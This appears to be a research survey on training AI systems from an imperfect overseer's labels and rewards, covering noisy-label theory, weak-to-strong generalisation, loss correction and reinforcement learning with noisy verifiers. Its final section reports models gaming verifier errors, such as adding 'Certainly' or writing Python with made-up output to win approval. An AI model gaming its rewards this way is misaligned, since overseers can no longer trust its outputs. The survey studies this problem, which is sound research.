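*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an algorithm whose error rate is only slightly above η. The algorithm minimises a convex loss and keeps its verdicts only for examples far enough from the boundary, where the error rate is low. It then repeats the process on the remaining examples. The paper also proves that minimising a single convex loss over the whole dataset can fail to do better than guessing. With random noise, a suitable convex loss works because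 the noise has the same expected effect on every label, but with bounded noise that effect varies in unknown ways.

The guarantee depends on the highest error rate for any question, which can be far above the average. Suppose 1% of the data consists of one type of question, and an overseer mislabels 30% of those questions and no others. The correct rule would disagree with only 0.3% of her labels, but the algorithm is guaranteed only to find a rule that disagrees with at most about 30% of them.

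Later work found that efficient algorithms can't do much better in general. The statistical-query learners that Kearns identified cope well with random noise, but *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) proved that any such learner needs more than polynomial resources to get an error rate below η, even if almost all the examples are free of noise. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) showed that no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can improve on η by more than a constant factor. The proof relies on a common assumption in cryptography, that random numbers are hard to distinguish from the slightly inaccurate outputs of a hidden linear formula. Later improvements include the method in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025),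 which needs close to the minimum number of examples when the classes are clearly separated.

These limits apply to the worst possible mix of questions, and ordinary data may be much easier to learn from. For example, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives algorithms that work when features follow a bell curve, even if the overseer does no better than a coin flip on some questions. But in iterated amplification, the mix of questions depends on how the overseer splits problems, so developers can't assume it will have such a convenient form.

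### How people's mistakes cluster

There is good evidence that human mistakes depend on the item. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers for each image. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label was wrong 9.0% of the time. If the workers had erred independently and at the same rate on every image, at least two of the three would have been wrong on only 8.3% of images. The published figures also imply that all three workers chose the same wrong label for about 240 images, an error that no vote among them could correct.

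Such clustering could still come from some classes being harder than others. To rule this out, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five groups of similar images and compared the mistakes in each group. If the mistakes depended only on the class, all five groups would show the same pattern. The patterns differed far more than expected by chance (p ≈ 10^−36).

In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong. For pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was incorrect. But some of the labels counted as wrong were not really mistakes. For images of a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

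These mistakes also lowered accuracy more than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues built a deliberately bad set of CIFAR-10 labels by choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. A standard network trained on these labels reached 77.7% accuracy on test images, 9 percentage points lower than with artificial noise that had the same transition matrix. With labels from a single worker per image, the gap was between 4.5 and 6 points on CIFAR-10 but only about 1 point on CIFAR-100. Networks also memorised the human mistakes more readily, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people mislabelling misleading images.

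Crowd workers looking at tiny, blurred pictures are an imperfect model of an expert who oversees difficult reasoning, but an expert probably also finds some questions more misleading than others. Replacing her with a language model wouldn't remove the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Correct answers to neighbouring questions

The assumption of bounded noise is even harder to defend when a model supplies the labels. A model that always gives the same answer to a question is either right or wrong about it, so e(x) is either 0 or 1. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) make this point in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and explain differently how a student can correct its teacher. Suppose that each mislabelled question has many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, and that the student tends to give neighbouring questions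 the same answer. To copy the teacher's mistake, the student would then have to get many of the neighbours wrong, so it fits the labels better overall by disagreeing with the teacher about that question.

Their theorem looks at each class separately and requires the teacher to mislabel a fraction α of the class that is below one half. Let d be the fraction of the class on which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels. If the student always gives neighbouring questions the same answer, then under some further conditions its true error rate is at most

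d + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here c measures how well the correctly labelled questions are connected to the mislabelled ones. Any large enough group that contains a fraction u of the correctly labelled questions must have neighbours among more than a fraction c × u of the mislabelled ones. If α and d are both 20% and c is 0.9, the student errs at most 13% of the time. If c is 0, the bound is 40%, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement.

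Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each text. The table gives the student's worst result over five training runs on the reviews the teacher labelled.

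| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the connection was weaker. On reviews the teacher hadn't labelled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones. A student that only counted words could have learned to look for "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduced all the teacher's mistakes.

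The student may learn to reject faulty divisions, even though the overseer overlooks them, if it groups them with other invalid steps, most of which she labels correctly. If it treats faulty divisions as a separate category, it may learn to accept them, because most of the labels in that category are wrong. Developers would find it hard to predict which will happen, since measuring c requires knowing which labels are correct.

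### Learning the hard clue from easy examples

Faulty divisions sometimes lead straight to an absurd result, such as 1 = 2, and the overseer would reject those steps even if she didn't notice the division. A student could learn from such examples that the division itself is a warning sign. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue that examples with both an easy and a hard clue can provide the connections that Lang and colleagues' theory needs.

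*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed how a small neural network learns from such examples. In the main experiment on artificial data, 40% of examples contained only easy clues, 30% only hard clues and 30% both. The teacher was a linear model that couldn't use the hard clues, so it guessed on the examples with only hard clues and reached 85.1% accuracy overall. But it labelled the examples with both kinds of clue almost perfectly. As a result, only about a quarter of the examples containing a hard clue had wrong labels, and the student could learn what the clue meant.

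Whether it did so depended on the size of the training set and on when training stopped.

| Training examples | Fit to the teacher's labels | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Memorises the mistakes | Close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | Memorises the mistakes | Higher than the teacher's |
| 20,000, early in training | Disagrees with the wrong labels | Almost perfect |
| 20,000, after further training | Fits more of the wrong labels | Declines |

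Oh and colleagues proved versions of the first three results for data with enough examples containing both clues. They observed the decline in experiments but did not prove it. Their explanation is that a student that has learned the clues already fits the correct labels, so the wrong labels dominate further training and the student starts to forget what it learned. In some of their experiments, the student's accuracy fell to the teacher's level or below.

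They found a similar but weaker pattern with pairs of handwritten digits, some of which they had made very faint. The teacher was right about 86% of the time. The student's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower than the teacher's with 500 training examples, 2.4 points higher with 1,000, and only 0.7 points higher with 2,500. Results varied by 1 to 4 points from run to run, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

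### A teacher who is slightly wrong everywhere

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They assume that a strong model already contains several "concepts", or ways of answering, such as a helpful persona and an unhelpful one. Training only needs to change how often the model uses each. The weak teacher uses the concepts in the desired proportions, but its answers within each concept are biased.

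In this setting, a student trained on the teacher's answers also learns the bias, and more data doesn't remove it. In another approach, label refinement, developers show the strong model some of the teacher's answers and have it write new ones to use as training labels. This avoids copying the teacher's answers directly, but the strong model may misidentify the concept they illustrate. If it picks the wrong persona 10% of the time, 10% of the new labels come from that persona, however many questions the developers add.

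Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does converge to the correct answers. It learns each concept from the strong model and uses the teacher's answers only to estimate how often each concept should appear. It works only if the teacher's version of each concept is recognisably closer to the matching concept than to any other. They consider the procedure impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

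A small experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and four smaller models providing the weak labels. Training on the weak labels made the strong model less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but only partly taught it the desired persona, while the simplified procedure did both.

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in where the teacher's mistakes lie. In the work of Lang and colleagues and of Oh and colleagues, the teacher is right about most related examples, and the student can use those to correct the rest. Somerstep and colleagues assume a bias that runs through all the teacher's answers of a given kind, so there may be no correct related examples to learn from. They also set a higher standard than beating the teacher, since a student can do that, as in the film-review experiment, and still keep some error that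 no amount of data removes.

Repeated rounds can make correctly labelled neighbours scarcer. The overseer originally labelled 30% of faulty divisions correctly, and a student with the right notion of similarity could have used those labels. Once a student learns to accept all faulty divisions, it labels every one of them "valid" for its successor. Unless the overseer checks some of them herself, any correction has to come from other kinds of step. The same process can also preserve a correction, since a student that learns to reject faulty divisions will pass that on.

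## Can training be corrected for a known pattern of mistakes?

If an overseer is consistently too strict or too lenient, developers who know her error rates can correct for them in training. The overseer in an earlier example records 30% of good answers as bad and 10% of bad answers as good. Without a correction, a student trained on her labels accepts an answer only if it is more than two thirds likely to be good. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to change the loss so that training on such labels aims at the same result as training on correct ones.

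For a given output of the student, let G be the loss if the correct label is "good" and B the loss if it is "bad". The developers need two replacement losses, g for answers the overseer labels "good" and h for answers she labels "bad". A good answer gets the label "good" 70% of the time, and a bad one gets it 10% of the time. For the average loss to come out right in both cases, g and h have to satisfy:

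0.7g + 0.3h = G

0.1g + 0.9h = B

The solution is g = 1.5G − 0.5B and h = (7/6)B − (1/6)G. A "good" label counts as one and a half times the loss for good minus half the loss for bad. For a good answer, the average loss is 0.7 × (1.5G − 0.5B) + 0.3 × ((7/6)B − (1/6)G). The B terms, −0.35B and +0.35B, cancel, and the G terms, 1.05G and −0.05G, add up to G. The same calculation for a bad answer gives B.

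If a is the chance that she records a good answer as bad, and b the chance that she records a bad one as good, the general solution is:

g = ((1 − b)G − aB) / (1 − a − b)

h = ((1 − a)B − bG) / (1 − a − b)

The correction works only if a + b is below 1. As a + b approaches 1, the correction needs more data because its shrinking denominator magnifies every label. In this example, Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data doubles, so the same guarantee requires about four times as many examples.

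Developers who only need verdicts can use a simpler method from the same paper. They multiply the loss on "good" labels by 0.6 and the loss on "bad" labels by 0.4, which moves the student's cut-off back to a true probability of one half. In general, the weight for "bad" labels is (1 − a + b)/2, and the two weights add up to 1.

### Backward and forward correction

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to neural networks and any number of classes. Its backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of the transition matrix T. With two labels, this gives the g and h above.

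Their forward correction changes the student's predictions instead. If the student gives an answer a 90% chance of being good, the predicted chance that the overseer labels it "good" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. Training compares this 64% with the label she gave. The student fits her labels best when its own probabilities, before the conversion, are correct. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, both corrections lead to the same model as clean labels would.

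The backward and forward corrections behave differently in practice. Suppose the overseer has labelled an answer "good" and the student gives it a 90% chance of being good. With the usual logarithmic loss, the backward-corrected loss is −0.99. If the student raises that chance to 99.9%, the loss falls to −3.5. This loss has no lower limit, so a student that can memorise individual labels can keep reducing it by becoming more certain of each one. The forward-corrected loss is 0.45 at 90% and never falls below 0.36.

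Patrini and colleagues compared the two on images with artificial label noise. In the rows with 60% noise, mislabeled images from each affected class were all given the label of one similar class. This affected five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and every class in CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy on test images, from a single training run in each case.

| Dataset and noise | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
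|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% spread evenly | 86.6% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% to a similar class | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% to a similar class | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Without added noise, the uncorrected network reached 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on CIFAR-100. Forward correction with the true matrix therefore recovered almost all the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, even though most labels in every class were wrong. Averaging over similar examples can't correct for labels that are mostly wrong. Backward correction was less accurate than forward correction throughout, and with mild noise it was worse than no correction. Patrini and colleagues suspect this is because inverting the matrix can produce weights of very different sizes.

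A student can still memorise its training labels when forward correction uses the true matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this with long training runs in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*. Accuracy was higher than without correction at first, then fell to the same level. If a student fits each label separately, its forward-corrected loss is lowest when it puts all its probability on the class most likely to have produced that label. With evenly spread noise, that class is the recorded label itself, so the student copies the overseer's mistakes. In the CIFAR-100 test above, that class would usually be the correct one, which may help explain why correction did so well there.

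Limiting memorisation helped in some tests but not all. Feng and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed, trained only a final layer, and blended pairs of training images. On CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, this raised the accuracy of forward correction from 42.9% to 82.5%. On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, the same method reached only 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training without correction. Retraining the whole network with the same blending reached 72.2%. In another test, giving each image up to ten noisy labels made forward correction almost as accurate as training on only the correct labels.

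### Estimating the matrix

Developers rarely know T, but they can estimate it without labels known to be correct, using examples whose class is almost certain. If an answer is certainly good, the chance that the overseer labels it "bad" is a. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they find an example to which this network gives that label with very high probability, and they use the network's probabilities for that example as one row of T.

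This method produced the last column of the table, and it failed on CIFAR-100. Patrini and colleagues blame the combination of heavy noise and only 500 images per class. A more basic problem is that when 60% of the images in each class carry the next class's label, more wrong images than right ones have that label, so the search picks its "certain" examples from the wrong class.

A small set of trusted answers avoids this problem. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) also starts with a network trained on the noisy labels, but estimates T by averaging that network's predicted probabilities over the trusted examples of each class. The final student trains with forward correction on the noisy examples and without correction on the trusted ones.

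*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates T by counting probable mistakes. A model trained on part of the data predicts the probability of each class for the remaining examples. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. An example counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts towards the most probable of those classes, and if it reaches none, it is left out. Using separate thresholds compensates for a model that is overconfident about some classes.

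Here is how the count might look for 1,000 of the overseer's labels.

| Her label | Counted as good | Counted as bad | All answers with this label | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 315 | 30 | 460 | 420 | 40 |
| Bad | 90 | 180 | 540 | 180 | 360 |

The last two columns scale up the counts to include the answers that reached no threshold. They imply that she recorded 180 of the 600 good answers as bad (30%) and 40 of the 400 bad answers as good (10%). Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the mistakes exactly if the model's probabilities are accurate enough and each label is more likely on its own class than on any other. The CIFAR-100 noise above would break the second condition.

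An inaccurate estimate moves the student's cut-off. Suppose developers check 100 answers they know are good and count how many the overseer rejected. If the true rate is 30%, sampling error alone can easily put the estimate anywhere from 21% to 39%. Even if they know b exactly, the student's cut-off could then be anywhere from 58% to 42%, instead of 50%. If they mix up the two rates, the cut-off rises to 83%, which is worse than the two thirds they started with.

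Some errors in the estimated rates do less harm. Overestimating both rates by ten percentage points leaves the cut-off at 50%, though the student becomes overconfident and rates an answer that is 80% likely to be good as 95% likely. This may partly explain why Natarajan and colleagues, who tested cases where the two true rates were equal, found that misstating the rates usually had little effect on accuracy.

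### Correcting after several rounds

If each round copies the previous round's labels and adds its own class-conditional noise, the transition matrices multiply. For symmetric flips, this gives the flipping rule from earlier. Developers who correct only at the end have to undo the whole product. The table assumes that each round flips 10% of two-way labels. The signal is the factor 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels.

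| Rounds | Labels that are wrong | Signal left | Weight on each label | Variance from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 24% | 0.51 | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 34% | 0.33 | 3.1 times | 9.3 times |
| 10 | 45% | 0.11 | 9.3 times | 87 times |

After five rounds, 0.8^5, or about 0.33, of the signal remains, so changing a label from "good" to "bad" has to change the corrected loss about three times as much as the ordinary loss. That raises the variance about ninefold, so developers need roughly nine times as many examples to average it out.

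Correcting in every round keeps the increase at 1.6 times, but it requires a sound estimate of the overseer's error rate each time. Suppose that in each round the overseer records 10% of good answers as bad and makes no other mistakes, while developers believe the rate is 5%. Each round then multiplies the probability the student gives to an answer being good by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. If each model's labels follow its probabilities, an answer that is 60% likely to be good falls to 57% after one round, 51% after three and 48% after four, so the student accepts it for the first three rounds and rejects it in the fourth.

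A single estimate of the overseer's error pattern can't be used for every round, because the model that helps the overseer keeps changing. Even within a round, the right error matrix depends on the question, since answers built from more sub-answers tend to be noisier.

### When one matrix does not fit

The overseer who overlooks faulty divisions shows how correction can fail. She mislabels 10% of ordinary steps but passes 70% of faulty divisions, which make up 5% of the data. If half the ordinary steps are valid, she rejects 10% of all valid steps and passes 15.7% of all invalid ones. A matrix with those two rates describes her average behaviour exactly.

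The correction formula gives the right results for ordinary steps. For faulty divisions, however, it puts the probability of being valid at (0.70 − 0.157) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.157), or 73%, when the true probability is zero. The student becomes slightly more confident in the mistake than it would from the overseer's uncorrected labels, because the formula attributes some of her "bad" labels to excessive strictness.

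A separate matrix for divisions would solve this, but developers would first have to know that divisions are a problem, and they can't learn that from the labels alone. Confident learning doesn't help if its model has learned from her labels to accept these steps. A random sample of 200 trusted steps would include about ten faulty divisions, which might be enough to reveal the pattern if somebody looked at divisions separately.

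Results on Clothing1M suggest this matters outside invented examples. Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from 50,000 images that had both noisy and curated labels. Forward correction on the million noisy images raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 curated labels alone reached 75.2%, and using them to fine-tune the corrected model reached 80.4%. Since the errors in this dataset depend on the individual image, a single matrix probably could not have removed most of them.

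### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers can also leave doubtful labels out of training. Confident learning removes examples flagged as mislabeled, then gives more weight to classes that lost more examples. For the overseer who mislabels 30% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a perfect filter would keep 70% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones. Each remaining good answer would then get a weight of 1/0.7, and each remaining bad one a weight of 1/0.9.

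Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer is correct, using the teacher's internal activations at the last word or symbol of the answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

On multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, about 98% of the selected answers from the Qwen3 teacher were correct. Students trained on them gained 93% to 104% as much as they would have from the same number of correct labels. On competition mathematics, students gained 89% to 92% as much, although only 69% of the selected answers were correct with the weakest teacher.

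Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of models on chess puzzles, with each student becoming the teacher of a larger one. The first teacher solved 6.9% of the puzzles. The table shows how many the largest student, Qwen3-14B, solved.

| Training | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the first teacher | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Through the chain | 39.1% | 48.2% |

Training on the same number of correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles gave 40.0%. Selection did better mainly because of which puzzles it kept. When the researchers replaced the few selected moves that disagreed with the official solutions, the directly trained student's score barely changed, going from 44.1% to 43.6%.

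The chain is encouraging for iterated amplification, but each new teacher has different activations and needs its own trust function, so the chain depended on a large supply of puzzles with known solutions. In a separate test, a trust function ranked a correct move above an incorrect one 76% of the time with 100 labelled examples, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. If the overseer supplied the "known" answers herself, the function would learn to trust faulty divisions. Trust functions also transferred poorly between kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

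They also favoured easier puzzles, which did no harm in this experiment but could in iterated amplification, where the questions get harder every round.

Developers can choose the cut-off for trust by measuring errors on a small labelled sample of the new questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take the measured noise rate among the n sample answers above a cut-off, add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), and require the total to stay below a target. Here δ is the accepted chance that the true noise rate exceeds this total. For a target of 10% noise, their rule kept 16% of the available labels. With δ at 5%, meeting that target requires at least 150 sample answers above the cut-off, even if all of them are correct. The guarantee is weaker than stated if developers try many cut-offs and keep the best.

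A second method relies on agreement between labellers. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Their labels came from a language model given three different prompts, and from three smaller models that tried to complete the reasoning from each step. A step passed a smaller model's test if more than half of that model's attempts reached the correct final answer.

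The method gives each step two scores: how much its labellers agree, and how much labellers agree on the 20 most similar steps. Splitting each score into high and low gives four groups. Training only on labels where both scores were high used 62% of the labels and worked almost as well as training on all of them. Adding steps that had low agreement themselves but high agreement on similar steps improved results on a type of cell absent from the training data, although training on those steps alone worked poorly.

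Chan and colleagues also selected 100,000 chains of reasoning with a balanced mix of the four groups. On the unfamiliar cell type, a model trained on these chains scored about 64.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 64.0 for a model trained on all 351,000. Training on the smaller set also gave better results on a different biological task. But when another model generated the reasoning, training on the full set gave a score of 70.6, compared with 68.4 and 69.7 for the selected sets, so the main benefit of selecting chains was that training needed less data.

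If every labeller accepts faulty divisions, however, they agree on each one and on the neighbouring steps, so the method places the faulty steps in its most trusted group. Chan and colleagues had some protection against this because their labellers used the correct final answer to each question. An overseer of very hard tasks would often not have that answer.

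## Does learning from the overseer's rewards change the outcome?

Developers can train the student with reinforcement learning instead of having it copy labels. The student writes its own answers, the overseer approves or rejects them, and training makes approved answers more common. One advantage, Christiano noted, is that if the overseer fails 1% of the time, whatever the answer, the average reward for any answer changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A terrible answer still gets a much lower reward than a good one, so a model that maximises reward should avoid it. He added that this protection weakens if training only approximately maximises the reward.

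His argument holds only if the 1% applies to every answer. Suppose the overseer always approves one kind of bad answer, which the model currently gives 1% of the time, and makes no other mistakes. Her average error rate is still 1%, but the reward for that kind of answer is wrong by 1, not 0.01. A student that copies the approved answers would give bad answers of this kind about as often as before, but one that maximises approval may learn to give them every time.

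### When approval drives out bad answers

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when the overseer's errors are random. The paper studies GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use to train language models on mathematics and code. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a verifier (a program or model in the overseer's role) gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to give answers that scored above average.

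The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the verifier approves, and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers that it rejects. Rad and colleagues combine them into one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

For the overseer who rejects 30% of good answers and approves 10% of bad ones, J is 0.6. The same quantity appears as 1 − a − b in loss correction.

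Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are bad. A good answer earns J more than a bad one on average, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns that gap into J/σ. The gap changes the log-odds of a bad answer in proportion to p(1 − p), because the model learns only from groups that contain both kinds. Converting log-odds back into a share brings in p(1 − p) again. With a learning rate of η, the result is

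dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some answers of each kind. The share of bad answers therefore falls towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and rises towards one if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change the final share.

This condition is easy to meet. An overseer who approves every good answer and 70% of the bad ones has a J of 0.3, which in theory is enough for the model to reach perfect accuracy. But training can't reinforce good answers if the model never gives any, which may happen as iterated amplification moves to harder questions. Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so noise can lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning.

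They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Software checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some results at random. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

| J | Bad programs approved | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
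| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was steeper than such a slightly misleading reward should cause. Rad and colleagues suspect that the model began writing overlong answers, which the software scored as zero, making J even more negative.

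At the same J, rejecting good programs did less harm than approving bad ones, which the equation can explain. When the model is wrong 87% of the time and the verifier approves only good programs, approvals are rare and σ is small, so each approval has a larger effect. By this calculation, learning starts about 2.3 times as fast as when the verifier approves 70% of bad programs. Late in training, rejecting good programs should do more harm, because p falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a good program, but only 1/t if it sometimes does.

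### A positive average with a negative exception

J can be positive on average but negative for one type of answer. Suppose a model is writing proofs. At first, half of them are sound, 48% contain ordinary mistakes and 2% contain a faulty division. The overseer approves 80% of the sound proofs, 10% of those with ordinary mistakes, and 95% of those with a faulty division, which tend to be short and tidy. She approves 13.4% of all the bad proofs, so J is 0.67 overall, but for proofs with a faulty division it is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15.

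For several types of answer, Rad and colleagues refer to the replicator equation, a model of natural selection:

dp_i/dt = p_i × (f_i − f̄)

Here p_i is the share of type i, f_i is its average reward after scaling, and f̄ is the average over all answers. A type spreads if f_i is greater than f̄. The table applies this to the proofs, with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Sound | Ordinary mistakes | Faulty division | Overseer approves | J |
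|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 47% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 74% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 80% | −0.04 |
| 20 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 87% | −0.15 |
| 40 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 94% | −0.15 |

Accuracy rises to 90% as training removes ordinary mistakes. After that, only proofs with faulty divisions earn more than the average reward, and they come to dominate while the overseer's approval keeps rising. Her standards never change, but J turns negative because it depends on which bad answers the model currently gives. Developers who measured J only before training would have expected the bad proofs to disappear.

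In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO itself, rare answers spread more slowly than this, so they might need more steps to take over than a real training run has. Copying the approved proofs is also slower. A student that copied them once would produce faulty divisions about 4% of the time. Each repetition would multiply the ratio of faulty to sound proofs by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the faulty ones would be in the majority after 19 rounds.

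### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Experiments confirm that a verifier's consistent mistakes can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 21% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16%.

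| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
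| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Models can often learn to work around a verifier's consistent rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved.

With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning. The verifier soon approved nearly everything, which left little to learn from. With "python", the models wrote code and made up its output. The verifier always approved these answers, but it always approved correct answers too, so J for the "python" answers was zero, not negative. These answers still took over because the models could always write Python and earn a reward, while their ordinary attempts succeeded only about a fifth of the time at first. An error can therefore take over even if the overseer rewards bad answers no more than good ones.

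Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with 51 short phrases. The outcome depended mainly on how common a phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be right. "Reason step by" appeared in 13% of early answers, mostly in poor ones, and rewarding it cut final accuracy to 2%. "Let me verify" was also associated with poor answers but appeared in only 6% of early answers, and final accuracy in that run reached 89%. How reliably a phrase earned approval also mattered, as the models didn't exploit "python" when it was approved only half the time.

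The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Approving near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than approving them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to aim too high or too low.

### How much noise is harmless?

Recent papers reached opposite conclusions about this, largely because they tested different kinds of noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. They randomly selected groups of answers to the same problem and flipped every test result in those groups. The average score stayed within 0.01 of the noise-free 0.890 at flip probabilities up to 20%, and within about 0.02 at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses.

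Flipping a whole group reverses every comparison within it. At a noise rate of 20%, the correct comparisons outnumber the reversed ones by four to one, and 60% of the signal remains on average. Flipping individual answers lowered the best score more. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without noise.

This noise was redrawn each time a problem came up, so no mistake lasted. Plesner and colleagues also tried language models as judges, whose mistakes can persist. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true score then fell while the judge's approval rose. They did only one run with each judge.

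Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the more optimistic findings. Earlier researchers reported that a model trained on entirely wrong reference answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers on a standard mathematics test. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 percentage points lower than the one trained on correct answers. Averaged over several tests, the gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

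The wrong answers in this dataset were mistakes the model had made earlier. It repeated them easily and earned 149% more reward than when trained on correct answers. For a question with a wrong reference answer, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the mistake the model tends to make, so J is negative for that question regardless of its average. Iterated amplification could easily create such labels, because copies of the model help produce its labels.

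Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

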